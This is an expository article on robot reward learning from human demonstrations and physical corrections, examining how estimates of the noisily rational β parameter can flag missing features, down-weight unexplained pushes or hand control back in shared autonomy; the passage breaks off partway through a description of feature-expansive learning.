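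For a given θ, write R(τ) for the reward of the demonstration. Its log-probability is

β R(τ) − log Σ exp(β R(option))

where the sum is over all the options. The derivative with respect to β is R(τ) minus the average reward that the model predicts at that β. If the prior favours no value of β, the likeliest one is therefore the one at which the predicted average equals the reward of the demonstration.

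At β = 0, the model predicts a random pick, so the expected reward is the average over all the options. As β grows, the expected reward rises towards the best available. The most likely β is the highest the robot considers if the person's demonstration is the best option, and the lowest if it is no better than a random pick. Under θ = (1, 0), D earns −3, while a random pick from the four trajectories earns −1.5 on average. D is also worse than a random pick under the other two weight vectors.

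So the estimate depends on the set of options as well as on the demonstration. If the example also contained ten very bad trajectories with features (−10, −10), D would look better by comparison. Under θ = (1, 0), and if the robot could choose any value of β, the most likely β for D would rise from zero to about 0.26, even though the person had done the same thing.

### Applying it to a robot arm

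Bobu and colleagues used 1,500 trajectories to stand in for everything a real arm could do. They drew random weight vectors of length one and planned the best trajectory for each. The demonstration is therefore compared with trajectories that are each good for some mixture of the known features. They admit that this sampling method has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

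On their grid, each of the three weights (for efficiency, distance to the table and closeness to the laptop) could be 0, 0.5 or 1 before they scaled the vector to length one. Without the all-zero vector and duplicates, there were 19 weight vectors. β could be 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 or 100. The robot compared all 171 pairs of a weight vector and a β value, starting with equal probabilities and updating them after each demonstration. The grid had no negative weights, so the robot could consider that someone wanted the cup close to the table, but not that she wanted it far away.

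The choice of sampled trajectories can affect the result. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that the noisily rational model treats near-identical trajectories as separate options. They tested this online with paths around an obstacle. When people could choose between one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% went left. With two similar paths added on the right, the model predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

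In a second experiment, they asked 12 people to demonstrate cup-carrying tasks on a robot arm, and repeated the inference with different random sets of 10 to 1,000 trajectories. They compared the standard model with one that gives less weight to a trajectory when many others have similar features. For single laptop demonstrations, the standard model's inferences varied more from set to set than the other model's when the sets had 100 trajectories or fewer. At 300 and 1,000, the two models no longer differed significantly. This gives some reassurance about using 1,500 trajectories, but the experiment measured the stability of the beliefs about θ, not of the estimated β.

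### Two clear cases with real demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues first checked their method on three demonstrations. A computer-planned demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible gave the correct θ and the highest β on the grid. When a person demonstrated the same preference, the correct θ was still the most likely, but β was lower. The third demonstration, also computer-planned, kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot had no feature for. It spread the probability over all the weight vectors at the lowest values of β. Because this demonstration was perfect, the low β came entirely from the missing feature.

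Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The motors supported the arm's weight, and everyone had time to practise. The researchers told the participants what to care about and ran the inference afterwards.

In one set of demonstrations, they asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, a preference the robot had a feature for. For 10 of the 12 demonstrations, the robot put high probability on the correct θ with a high β. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, it still identified the correct θ, and with more certainty than from one good demonstration. But the most likely β was about 1, compared with 100 for the good demonstration shown as an example.

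The robot can become more certain of θ while its estimate of β falls, because β describes how well θ explains the whole set of demonstrations. The four-trajectory example gives the same pattern if the robot also considers β = 1. After ten demonstrations of A and two of D, the robot assigns about 98% of the probability to θ = (1, 0) with β = 1. A higher β would make the two bad demonstrations too unlikely, and a lower β would make the ten good ones too unlikely.

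In another set of demonstrations, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. The robot gave similar, low probabilities to all the weight vectors and favoured low values of β. Combining the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest β, so more input about a missing feature made the robot less confident in its features. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) reports that when input is poorly explained, β is low for every hypothesis, however many demonstrations the robot receives. That holds here, but the measure misleads in two other cases in the study.

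The two clear cases are good evidence that β can separate a known feature from an unknown one when the demonstrations differ this much. We can infer less from them about how reliable a flag would be in someone's home. The task was simple, the robot had only three features, and Bobu and colleagues judged the results by looking at the posteriors. They didn't report how often a flag with a given threshold would have been right.

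### Checking while the person is still moving

A robot can sometimes make this check before a demonstration is complete. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to shared control, in which a person steers an arm and the robot helps her towards what it infers she wants. The robot has a list of possible intents, such as reaching a particular goal, each with its own reward. If the estimated β is below a threshold for every intent, the robot concludes that hers is missing from the list.

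Their estimate needs no sampled trajectories, because they approximate the sum over all the options from the best trajectory for each intent. Written in terms of reward, it is

β = tk / 2G

where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in the robot's action. G is the shortfall: the best reward available from the start, minus the best total she can still reach after what she has done. With k = 7, a shortfall of 7 after ten steps gives β = 5, while a shortfall of 70 gives β = 0.5. The factor t is there because a person has more chances to make mistakes as time goes on, so the same shortfall is less suspicious after a long movement than after a short one.

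Zurek and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that followed an ideal path to a goal missing from the robot's list. Both known goals explained the movement badly, but one explained it better than the other. The robot's belief in that goal quickly rose to 1, and a robot that shared control according to this belief would have taken over completely and steered towards the wrong place. The estimated β stayed low for both goals, so a robot that used β instead would have left the person in full control.

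### Choosing the threshold

A value of β means little by itself. If the designer measures every distance in centimetres instead of metres, the features become 100 times larger, and β must be 100 times smaller to give the same predictions. β still depends on the units, and on which trajectories the robot samples, even if the length of θ is fixed. A threshold on β that works for one task may therefore be useless for another.

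Bobu and colleagues argue that only the relative size of β matters, and suggest calibrating the threshold ε with a few simulated demonstrations, like the ones they used to check the method. The designer can generate some demonstrations from preferences the robot's features can represent and some from preferences they can't, then set ε between the two groups of β estimates.

However, planned demonstrations are more precise than human ones. In the perfect demonstrations, β was 100 for a known feature and near the bottom of the grid for an unknown one, so a designer who saw only those might reasonably set the threshold at 10. The robot would then have flagged the 12 laptop demonstrations taken together, where the most likely β was about 1, even though it had the right feature and had found the right weights. A threshold for real users has to allow for how imprecisely people guide an arm, so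 the designer also needs some human demonstrations whose purpose is known.

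## Whether low confidence shows noise or a missing feature

When a robot raises the flag, it has found that its features explain the person's input badly. It takes a further argument to conclude that she cares about something outside its features:

1. If the robot's features sufficed, her input would be close to optimal for some θ.
2. Her input isn't close to optimal for any θ.
3. So a feature is missing.

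Bobu and colleagues make much the same argument in their 2020 paper. The conclusion follows from the premises, at least if "missing" loosely includes features that the robot has learned or combined badly. But either premise can be false. If the first is false, the robot may ask about a feature that doesn't exist. If the second is false, some wrong θ explains her input well, and the robot never notices that a feature is missing.

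*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two ways of interpreting a low confidence estimate. Earlier methods, including those of Bobu and colleagues from 2018 and 2020, are described as treating it as noise and so learning less from the person's input. A later method treats it as a sign of a missing feature and asks the person for that feature. The 2018 and 2020 robots do learn less after a low estimate, but the 2020 paper presents a low β as a sign that the hypothesis space is wrong.

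Lourenço and colleagues take a firmer position, writing that if β is low, the mismatch "has to be" the result of the robot's features. When no feature can explain a correction, even after the robot allows for objects that have moved, the robot asks the person to demonstrate a new feature. If the low β came from a clumsy push, the person would then have to teach a feature she never cared about.

How much to trust a flag also depends on how often inputs concern a missing feature. Suppose that β is low for 80% of the inputs that concern a missing feature, and for 20% of the inputs that don't, because people are sometimes clumsy. If half of all inputs concern a missing feature, a flag is right 80% of the time. If one in ten does, it is right 31% of the time. These numbers are invented. For a real robot, designers would need to know how often β is low in each case, and what share of its users'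 inputs concern a missing feature.

### Poor input from a person whose features the robot has

The first premise assumes that the person can carry out what she intends, that any mistakes she makes are of the kind the noisily rational model predicts, and that she is choosing from the options the robot thinks she has. If her input is far from optimal for every θ, one of these assumptions, rather than the list of features, could be wrong.

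In the example with four trajectories, D does worst on both of the robot's features. One person demonstrates D to keep the cup away from her body. Another cares only about the laptop and means to demonstrate A, but she loses her grip on the arm and it swings along D. The robot records the same path both times, so it estimates β as 0.1 for both people.

The noisily rational model at least allows for slips like this. They should partly cancel out over many demonstrations, as they did when 12 people guided the cup around the laptop.

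### When most people err in the same way

Bobu and colleagues also found a case in which people's deviations didn't cancel out. They asked participants to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, the distance to the table summed over every point on the path. The best trajectory under this feature drops straight to the table and stays just above it until the end. Most participants instead lowered the cup gradually, which made the movement smoother and more natural.

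These demonstrations looked noisy under the robot's model. After a single one, the robot favoured several weight vectors that gave the table a high weight, but none stood out. From that demonstration alone, a designer could easily have thought that the feature was missing or that the person was careless. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it put a high probability on the correct weights, with a reasonably high β.

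More data helped even though most people deviated in the same direction. Pooling works as long as each demonstration is a little more probable under the correct θ than under any other candidate, even if the errors don't cancel out. If a gradual descent is 1.5 times as probable under the table weights as under the next best weights, 12 of them favour the table weights by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130. For the same reason, if a shared habit fitted some other θ slightly better, more demonstrations would make the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

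The 12 demonstrations also came from 12 people. A household robot would more likely get its demonstrations from the same one or two people, whose personal habits wouldn't average out. For example, someone with a stiff shoulder might swing the arm wide in every demonstration.

It's also debatable whether the participants made an error. The researchers told them to keep the cup close to the table, but not that the robot would add up the distance at every point. The participants may also have cared about a smooth movement, and the robot had no feature for smoothness, only a related one for efficiency (the sum of squared speeds). If so, part of the mismatch came from a missing feature. A reward with an extra term for smoothness can predict the same demonstrations as a model of people who find abrupt movements hard to perform. The two explanations differ in what the person wants the robot to do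 next. If she only finds it hard to push the arm down quickly, she would be happy for the robot to do it.

Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't show whether the hypothesis space is wrong or the noisily rational model of the person is wrong.

The model can also be wrong because people attend to features unevenly. Merker and colleagues point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people may not cleanly separate what they mean to convey about each feature, even when the robot has all the relevant ones. A single β can't describe someone who is careful about the laptop and careless about the cup's height, because it will come out somewhere in between. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own β in their simulated teacher and set it to zero for any feature the teacher neglects.

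### When the person had other options

The robot may also be wrong about what else the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

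If the robot instead has features only for price and quantity, and considers only people who like low prices and plenty of peanuts, the shopper has picked the worse pack under every hypothesis. β is low, so the robot concludes that it is missing a feature. The packaging did affect what she bought, and the robot has no feature for it, but she doesn't care about it. If the robot asked her about it and added a preference for flashy packs to her reward, it would repeat the original mistake of treating the packaging's influence as a preference.

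Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error choice set misspecification. The person picks from one set of options, and the robot interprets her choice as if she had picked from another. The error is easy to notice when she chooses something the robot thought impossible, so they studied cases where her choice is in both sets. They simulated these in small grid worlds with patches of lava, where the robot learned how much the person minded lava and how much she minded each extra step. Her true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses, so no feature was missing.

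In one of their experiments, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, since people tend to hear "goal" as the place where a task ends. The robot treated reaching the goal as one feature among several, and also considered a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person demonstrated the best path she had in mind, a long one with some lava on it. The robot concluded that she had rejected the lava-free path, so its beliefs about the weights were badly wrong. They were also more spread out than those of a robot that knew which paths she was considering. In the arm experiments, a missing feature also produced widely spread beliefs, so a robot can't tell from the spread whether it lacks a feature or has misjudged the person's options.

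Freedman and colleagues then drew the two sets of options at random, with 24 cases for each type of mismatch. They measured regret, the true reward that the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type, so most of these errors did no harm. However, when the best demonstration was in both sets, robots that assumed too many options tended to be less certain than they should have been, and robots that assumed too few tended to be too certain.

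The worst results came when the person's and the robot's sets each contained options that the other lacked, and only the robot's set contained the best demonstration. The average regret was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options and some extra ones, again including the best, the average was 0.23. Freedman and colleagues trace the worst cases to demonstrations that were the poorest options in the robot's set. In one of their examples, the person had only bad paths to choose from and showed the slightly better one. Every other path the robot considered was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that she liked long paths and lava, when she disliked both.

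They kept β fixed, so their results are about the weights. An estimated β would probably have been high in that last example, because the demonstration is the best available for someone who likes lava. A wrong set of options can therefore hide a problem as well as suggest one that isn't there.

Freedman and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of a large set of options, because this makes the worst type of mismatch less likely. This advice is less clearly good for a robot that estimates β. Each added path that is better than any the person could manage makes her look less competent, and a false alarm more likely. They also suggest that the robot could check its assumptions about the person's options with her, which would help whether or not it estimates β. However, their experiments used random sets of options, which they acknowledge isn't a realistic model of how people's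 options are limited.

### A known feature can stand in for the missing one

The second premise fails when the person's input happens to be close to optimal for some θ that doesn't reflect what they want. This happened when people kept the cup away from their own bodies and some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred that only the laptop mattered and estimated a high β, so it would not have flagged a problem.

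Other participants started from the same position but ignored the laptop and took the shortest route that avoided their bodies. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred almost nothing about θ and favoured the lowest values of β, as it should have.

So two people could follow the same instruction in the same scene, and only one of them would trigger the flag. Bobu and colleagues call this a clear limitation of their method, but add that its inferences are still reasonable, because the robot either does its task well using another feature or has low confidence in its interpretation. That is less reassuring once the person or the laptop moves, because nothing prompts a robot that is confident about the laptop to ask her anything.

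When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, although β was slightly higher for the hypothesis that only the laptop matters. Some paths went around the laptop as if it mattered, but the paths that ignored it offset that impression. This variety within the scene came from people's different ideas of how to keep a cup away from themselves, and the researchers hadn't arranged for it. If one person had taken the same path around the laptop 12 times, the robot would have had no sign of a problem.

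The robot therefore can't conclude from a high β that its features suffice, even though a low β is some evidence that one is missing.

### Why a richer hypothesis space makes this worse

The robot raises a flag only if β is low for every θ, so each feature the designer adds gives it another chance to find an explanation. Suppose the designer adds features that are unrelated to what the person wants and that each rank the four trajectories in a random order. Each new feature has a one in four chance of ranking D first. With five features, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%. With ten, it is about 94%. If a feature does rank D first, the robot can explain D with a high β by putting all the weight on that feature, and it raises no flag.

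A real arm can follow far more than four paths, so a random feature is less likely to rank the demonstrated one first. But the demonstration only has to rank near the top, and the robot can also try weighted combinations of features, both of which make a chance fit more likely.

Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot needs additional, diverse input to expose such false explanations. If the person demonstrates D again in the same scene, the random feature that explained it the first time will explain it again. If she instead gives demonstrations in three different scenes, with four possible paths in each, a given random feature has to rank her path first in all three to explain her choices. The chance of that is one in 64. With ten random features, the chance that at least one does so is about 15%, compared with 94% after a single scene.

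A feature correlated with the missing one is harder to rule out than a random one, because it keeps explaining her input as long as the correlation holds. The robot needs scenes that break the correlation, such as one with the laptop across the table from the person. It can't plan such a scene, because it doesn't know that her body matters. But it knows which feature it is relying on, so it could ask for another demonstration after someone has moved the laptop.

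### What repetition in the same scene can show

Varied scenes help with the second premise. For the first, having the person repeat the task in the same scene can be more useful. If she is just clumsy, her errors should scatter, but if she cares about a feature the robot lacks, she will deviate in the same direction each time.

An invented example with the four trajectories illustrates this. Suppose one person demonstrates D three times, and another demonstrates A, then B, then D. A and B tie for best under equal weights, so the second person might care equally about the laptop and the height of the cup and have slipped badly on her third attempt. In both cases, more than 99.9% of the probability lies on β = 0.1, so the robot can't distinguish the two people by its estimate of β.

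Adding a third feature, distance to the person's body, gives D a probability of 0.95 under weights that count only this feature. The old model, with θ = (1, 0) and β = 0.1, gives D a probability of 0.214. Three demonstrations of D are therefore (0.95 / 0.214)³, or about 88, times as likely under the new model. If the new model divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three paths, the demonstrations A, B and D are about 55 times less likely under it than under the old model.

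The factor of 88 overstates the evidence for the new feature, because the feature favours D and someone proposed it only after the person had demonstrated D. If she had demonstrated C three times, someone could have proposed a feature that favours C. A fairer comparison would average over four possible features, one for each path, all chosen in advance. This is equivalent to a model in which she takes her favourite path 95% of the time and the robot doesn't know beforehand which path that is.

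| Demonstrations | Probability with the known features, θ = (1, 0) and β = 0.1 | Probability if she has an unknown favourite path | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.214 | 0.250 | Favourite path, by a factor of 1.2 |
| D, D, D | 0.0098 | 0.214 | Favourite path, by a factor of 22 |
| A, B, D | 0.0146 | 0.0002 | Known features, by a factor of 73 |

A single demonstration of D, however strange it looks, is almost no evidence for a missing feature. Nearly all the evidence comes from her repeating it. The robot only has to check whether she is more consistent than someone choosing with β = 0.1 would be, which it can do without knowing what the feature is.

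However, the comparison can distinguish a missing feature only from errors that vary in direction. When people lowered the cup gradually, their deviations were mostly in the same direction. If someone's chair leaves her room to guide the arm only along path D, she will demonstrate D every time, even if she cares only about the laptop. The robot would then find strong evidence for a preference she doesn't have.

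To help tell these explanations apart, the robot could perform A and D itself and ask her which she prefers. If D was the only path she could manage, she should pick A, and if she was protecting her body, she should pick D. Answering takes little physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered preference queries with 12 others who had guided an arm in an earlier study. The average rating of physical demand was 3.8 for those who answered queries and 31.7 for those who guided the arm. Answering may not take less mental effort, though, because the difference in overall workload was smaller and not statistically significant. A person answering such a query can also overlook something, like the shopper with the peanuts.

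There seems to be no published test of this separation from 2023 to October 2026, though someone may have run one under another name. Lourenço and colleagues ask, in their list of future work, how a robot could tell whether its confidence is low because of its features or because the noisily rational model is wrong. The two 2026 papers by Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features and look for those that the person's teaching covered badly, so they don't test whether a poor demonstration points to a feature that isn't on the list.

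## Learning less from input the features cannot explain

When a robot's features explain a person's push poorly, the robot can respond sensibly without knowing whether it lacks a feature or the person pushed clumsily. In both cases the push is unreliable evidence about the feature weights, so the robot can learn less from it. This protects what the robot has already learned, but it doesn't reveal what the person meant.

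Corrections need this protection most, because a single push changes many features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop and, in doing so, also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The standard update treats every change in a known feature as intended, so it also changes the weights of features she didn't mean to correct. Researchers call this *unintended learning*.

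### Four responses to a low β

Bobu and colleagues suggest four ways to use an estimate of β, depending on the robot's situation:

- The robot stops and asks the person what she meant. This suits close collaboration, such as handling an object together.
- It discards the input and carries on. This suits an assistive robot that does a task near a person and gets only an occasional push from her.
- It plans the path with the highest expected reward, averaged over everything it still believes about θ and β. This suits a robot whose planner can handle uncertainty.
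- It does the same but multiplies each hypothesis's reward by its β. This suits a robot that should give priority to the parts of the task it is surest about.

Averaging discounts bad input automatically. In the earlier four-trajectory example, demonstration D leaves the three weight vectors about as probable as before, so the robot's average weights, and therefore its plan, stay the same. After demonstration A, the average weight on the laptop is about 2.5 times the average weight on height. If the robot also multiplies by β, the ratio rises to about 4.8, because the hypotheses that explain A well count for more.

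### Estimating β from wasted effort

Comparing every θ with every β takes too long when the input is a push, so Bobu and colleagues assume that the person chooses her push in two steps. She first decides what features the corrected path should have, and then looks for the easiest push that produces them.

Let u be the torques that the push causes at the arm's joints. The push's effort is λ‖u‖², where ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques and λ sets how much she minds effort. Pushes that lead to the same feature totals have the same θ·Φ for any θ, so they differ only in effort. Under the noisily rational model, the probability of each of these pushes is proportional to exp(−βλ‖u‖²). The robot can therefore estimate β without knowing θ.

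To do this, it searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same feature totals. After an approximation of the sum over all such pushes, the log-probability of the actual push is, apart from a constant,

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, one for each joint. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

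This has the same form as the estimate for shared control, with wasted effort in place of lost reward.

Suppose an arm has seven joints, λ is 1, and the robot's only feature is the cup's height above the table. One person wants the cup lower and pushes the arm almost straight down, with ‖u‖² = 10. The smallest push that lowers the cup as far has ‖u*‖² = 9, so β is 7/2, or 3.5. Another person pushes just as hard but mainly twists the robot's hand to turn the cup upright, which also lowers the cup a little. The smallest push that lowers it that far has ‖u*‖² = 3, so β is 7/14, or 0.5. The robot has no feature for the cup's tilt, so it treats most of her effort as wasted.

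The formula uses the amount of wasted effort, not its share of the total, so β also depends on how hard people push. If the features change in proportion to the push, doubling the force in the same direction divides β by four.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | 10 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twist | 10 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Downward, twice as hard | 40 | 36 | 0.875 |
| Twist, about a third as hard | 1 | 0.3 | 5 |

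In this example, a gentle twist gets a higher β than a firm push in nearly the right direction, even though the robot has no feature for what the twist was meant to do. Dividing the wasted effort by the total effort would remove this effect, but the result would no longer be the β of the noisily rational model.

The number of known features also matters, because u* has to change every one of them as much as the actual push does. With seven independent features, each changing in proportion to the push, only the actual push would do this, so no effort would count as wasted and β would be unlimited whatever the person meant.

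In practice, Bobu and colleagues calculate a separate β for each feature, because people tend to change more than one by accident. This avoids the problem, but it can make β too low when someone wants two changes at once. Suppose a person pushes diagonally, with ‖u‖² = 10, and half of this effort lowers the cup and half moves it away from the laptop. The smallest push for either change alone has ‖u*‖² = 5, so β is only 0.7 for each feature, even though the robot has both features and the person meant to change them.

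### Turning β into a smaller update

To judge whether a β is low, the robot needs examples for comparison. Bobu and colleagues defined a variable, E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain a push and 0 if they can't. They knew E for each push they collected because they had told people what to correct. For each feature, they fitted one chi-squared distribution to the β values of the explained pushes and another to those of the unexplained ones.

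When the robot receives a new push, it compares how likely the push's β is under each distribution. It then uses Bayes' rule, with a prior of 50%, to calculate P(E = 1 | β). If a β of 0.5 is four times as likely for an unexplained push as for an explained one, this probability is 20%.

The robot also considers the feature change itself, ΔΦ = Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned). If E = 1, its model expects a change that increases the reward. If E = 0, the model treats the change as random noise around zero, with probability density N(ΔΦ). The update is

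new θ = old θ + αw ΔΦ

where

w = P(E = 1 | β) exp(θ·ΔΦ) / [P(E = 1 | β) exp(θ·ΔΦ) + P(E = 0 | β) N(ΔΦ)]

The θ in the second formula is the new value, so the robot has to solve the two equations together numerically. The factor w ranges from 0, where the robot does not change its weights, to 1, where it makes the full standard update.

Suppose exp(θ·ΔΦ) and N(ΔΦ) are equal for the twisting push, so that w is 20%. The push lowers the height total by 0.1, and α is 0.5. The standard update would reduce the weight on height by 0.05, while the discounted one would reduce it by 0.01. Ten such pushes would still reduce it by about 0.1, as much as two pushes under the standard rule. The method slows unintended learning and stops it only if w is close to zero.

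The prior matters here, as it does for a flag. If pushes rarely concern a missing feature, a robot that assumes a 50% chance that they do will be much too cautious.

The designer also has to choose how widely N spreads. If the spread is far too wide or far too narrow, N(ΔΦ) approaches zero and w approaches 1, so the robot goes back to learning from everything. The choice of λ matters less, because changing it rescales the β values of both the labelled pushes and the new ones.

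### Does β separate real pushes?

Bobu and colleagues recruited 12 people to correct a robot arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup along a fixed path and did not learn from the corrections. The researchers asked participants to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from their own bodies, or its angle, and to push the arm only once during the task.

Afterwards, the researchers gave the robot different subsets of these features and calculated what β would have been with each. The same push could count as explained with one subset and unexplained with another, so the comparison didn't depend on differences in how people pushed.

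β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). For unexplained pushes it was close to zero. For explained ones, it had a higher average and varied more, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to differences in how well people pushed. The unexplained pushes still changed the known features by a noticeable amount, so a robot using the standard update would have learned something false from them.

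This is good evidence that β differs on average, but it doesn't show how often the robot would misjudge a single push. The wide range for explained pushes suggests that some clumsy but relevant corrections would look unexplained.

### Does the robot learn better?

In a second study, the robot learned while people corrected it. Bobu and colleagues compared the standard update, which has a fixed β, with the discounted one, both when the robot had the relevant feature and when that feature was missing. The 12 participants had never used this robot before.

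In two of the four tasks, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers first showed participants the faulty path and the desired one. When the robot lacked the feature, they also asked participants to correct any other unwanted changes, which let them try to repair unintended learning.

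Regret was the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the robot lacked the feature, regret was significantly lower with the discounted update (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991).

The researchers also measured the total distance the weights moved during learning, which is longer when the weights move back and forth. With the discounted update, this distance was shorter when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.0025) and again not significantly different when the robot had it (p = 0.1584).

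A p-value of 0.9991 means that the average regret was almost the same, so any harm from caution in these tasks was probably small, though a non-significant difference doesn't prove there was none. It's less clear how the method would handle a feature nobody had thought of, because the researchers had calibrated it on similar pushes, including corrections to the table distance and the cup's angle.

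Participants reported less unintended learning with the discounted update, on a scale that included whether they had to undo their own corrections. The published result is F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046. That F value with those degrees of freedom should give a p-value of about 0.02, but the difference is significant either way. Participants' ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted and whether it understood them did not differ significantly between the methods.

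### What caution costs

Those ratings fit what the method can do. If a person twists the robot's arm to turn her cup upright, a robot using the method avoids wrongly learning to carry the cup lower, but the cup stays tilted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2018, calling the method a first step and writing that a robot should ideally also identify the missing features and add them to its model.

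The person may not realise that the robot has discounted her push, and she may try again with more force. By the formula above, a harder push in the same direction gets an even lower β, so the robot may learn less from her second attempt than from her first.

The need for calibration is another drawback. The researchers could label the pushes because they had told people what to correct, but when someone pushes a robot at home, the purpose of the push is usually unknown. Bobu and colleagues say they can't yet calibrate the method automatically. To collect unexplained pushes, a designer also has to think of things people might care about and deliberately leave them out of the feature set. The method then relies on pushes about unforeseen features looking like pushes about the features the designer left out.

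Losey and colleagues reduce unintended learning more simply, without labelled pushes, by updating only the weight of the feature that best matches the push. If someone moves the cup away from the laptop and her hand dips slightly, the robot changes only the laptop weight. This helps when the robot has the feature she meant. But if she is correcting the tilt and the robot has no feature for it, the robot still changes the weight of the known feature that fits best, whereas a robot that estimates β can leave all its weights unchanged.

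Learning less from poorly explained pushes can also backfire when the robot has every feature it needs but the person pushes inaccurately. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) warn that a robot ignoring these pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person. Before the robot works with real people, their method trains a neural network on simulated people who make mistakes. The network adds a correction to the standard update so that more of these imperfect pushes move the weights towards the right values.

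In a study of StROL, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. StROL led to less time spent correcting the robot and lower regret than either the 2020 method or the one-feature rule. Some participants gave up after a few corrections when using the two older methods.

The tasks involved only features that the robot had, so the study tested how well the methods cope with noise. StROL also had an advantage, because its training had covered the preferences in two of the three tasks. When Mehta and colleagues trained StROL on the wrong preferences in a simulation with a robot arm, its regret did not differ significantly from that of the 2020 method (p = 0.31). The results therefore show a weakness of discounting, but we can't tell from them which method is better when a feature is missing.

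A robot that discards a push also discards the fact that the person intervened. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to study what a robot can learn from the moment of intervention. One assumption tested was that the person sees the robot's behaviour as getting worse until she intervenes. Models trained on the movement before each intervention predicted corrections well. Perhaps a robot could learn from the intervention that its current path is unacceptable even when it can't explain the push, but Wang did not test this with missing features.

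### Giving control back to the person

In shared control, a robot that doesn't understand the person can simply stop helping. Zurek and colleagues let β determine how much of the movement comes from the person and how much from the robot. The person's share is

min(1, 1/β)

where β is the estimate for the most likely intent on the robot's list. At β = 5, the movement is 20% hers and 80% the robot's. At β = 1 or below, she has full control. Since the cut-off is fixed at 1, the designer has to scale the rewards so that this value makes sense for the task.

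Handing back control avoids the main drawback of discounting a push, because the person can finish the task herself. When the robot concludes that her intent is missing from its list, it also asks for a few demonstrations, learns a reward function from them with a neural network, and adds this as a new intent. The next time she does the task, the robot can recognise the intent and help.

Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people, most with a technical background, who steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. Participants had to reach a goal on the robot's list, reach a goal that wasn't on it, and pour from a cup, which the robot also had no intent for. The researchers compared their method against no assistance and against a standard form of assistance that fixes β at 1 and takes over more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

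For the known goal, the robot that estimated β reduced the number of key presses people needed and followed the intended path more closely than they did without help. A non-inferiority test showed that it was not worse than the standard assistance by more than a set margin. This supports the claim that caution does little harm more directly than a non-significant difference would.

On the two unfamiliar tasks, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and needed less effort (p = 0.0005) with the cautious robot than with the standard assistance, which pulled the arm towards a known goal and sometimes kept people from pouring at all in the pouring task. Before learning, though, the cautious robot was practically the same as no assistance. Participants rated it poorly on understanding and usefulness, as they did the other methods.

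Each participant then gave five demonstrations of each unfamiliar task. After learning from them, the robot reduced participants' effort in both tasks compared with no assistance. It also made the movement more efficient in the pouring task, but improved neither efficiency nor accuracy in the simpler task of reaching a new goal. Participants rated the robot well on the unfamiliar tasks only after it had learned from the demonstrations.

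A low β is ambiguous in this method too. Zurek and colleagues note that someone who steers very badly towards a known goal can appear to be doing something new. The robot would then stop helping a person who probably needs help, and ask her to demonstrate a task it already knows. They also point out that a simulator doesn't reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm with a joystick, so these false alarms could be more common in practice.

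The robot adds a complete reward function for one task to its list. If the person wants the robot to keep the cup away from her body whenever it carries the cup, she may have to demonstrate this separately for each task. If the robot had a feature for the cup's distance from her body, it could include that preference in the reward for every task.

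## Asking the person to show the missing feature

A robot that can't explain a push could also ask the person to teach it the one feature it lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL), Bobu and colleagues have the person do this with *feature traces*, which are movements of the robot's arm from states where the feature is high to states where it is low. To teach the robot about her laptop, she places its hand directly above the laptop and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

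Unlike a demonstration of the task, a trace only shows how one quantity changes. It doesn't have to reach any goal, and it often starts in a state that the person would never want to see while the robot is working. Once the robot can calculate the quantity, it can use it in every later task.

### From a push to a new feature

The method runs while the robot is doing a task:

1. The robot follows the best path under its current weights, and the person pushes the arm.
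2. The robot estimates β for the push. If β is at or above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual and carries on.
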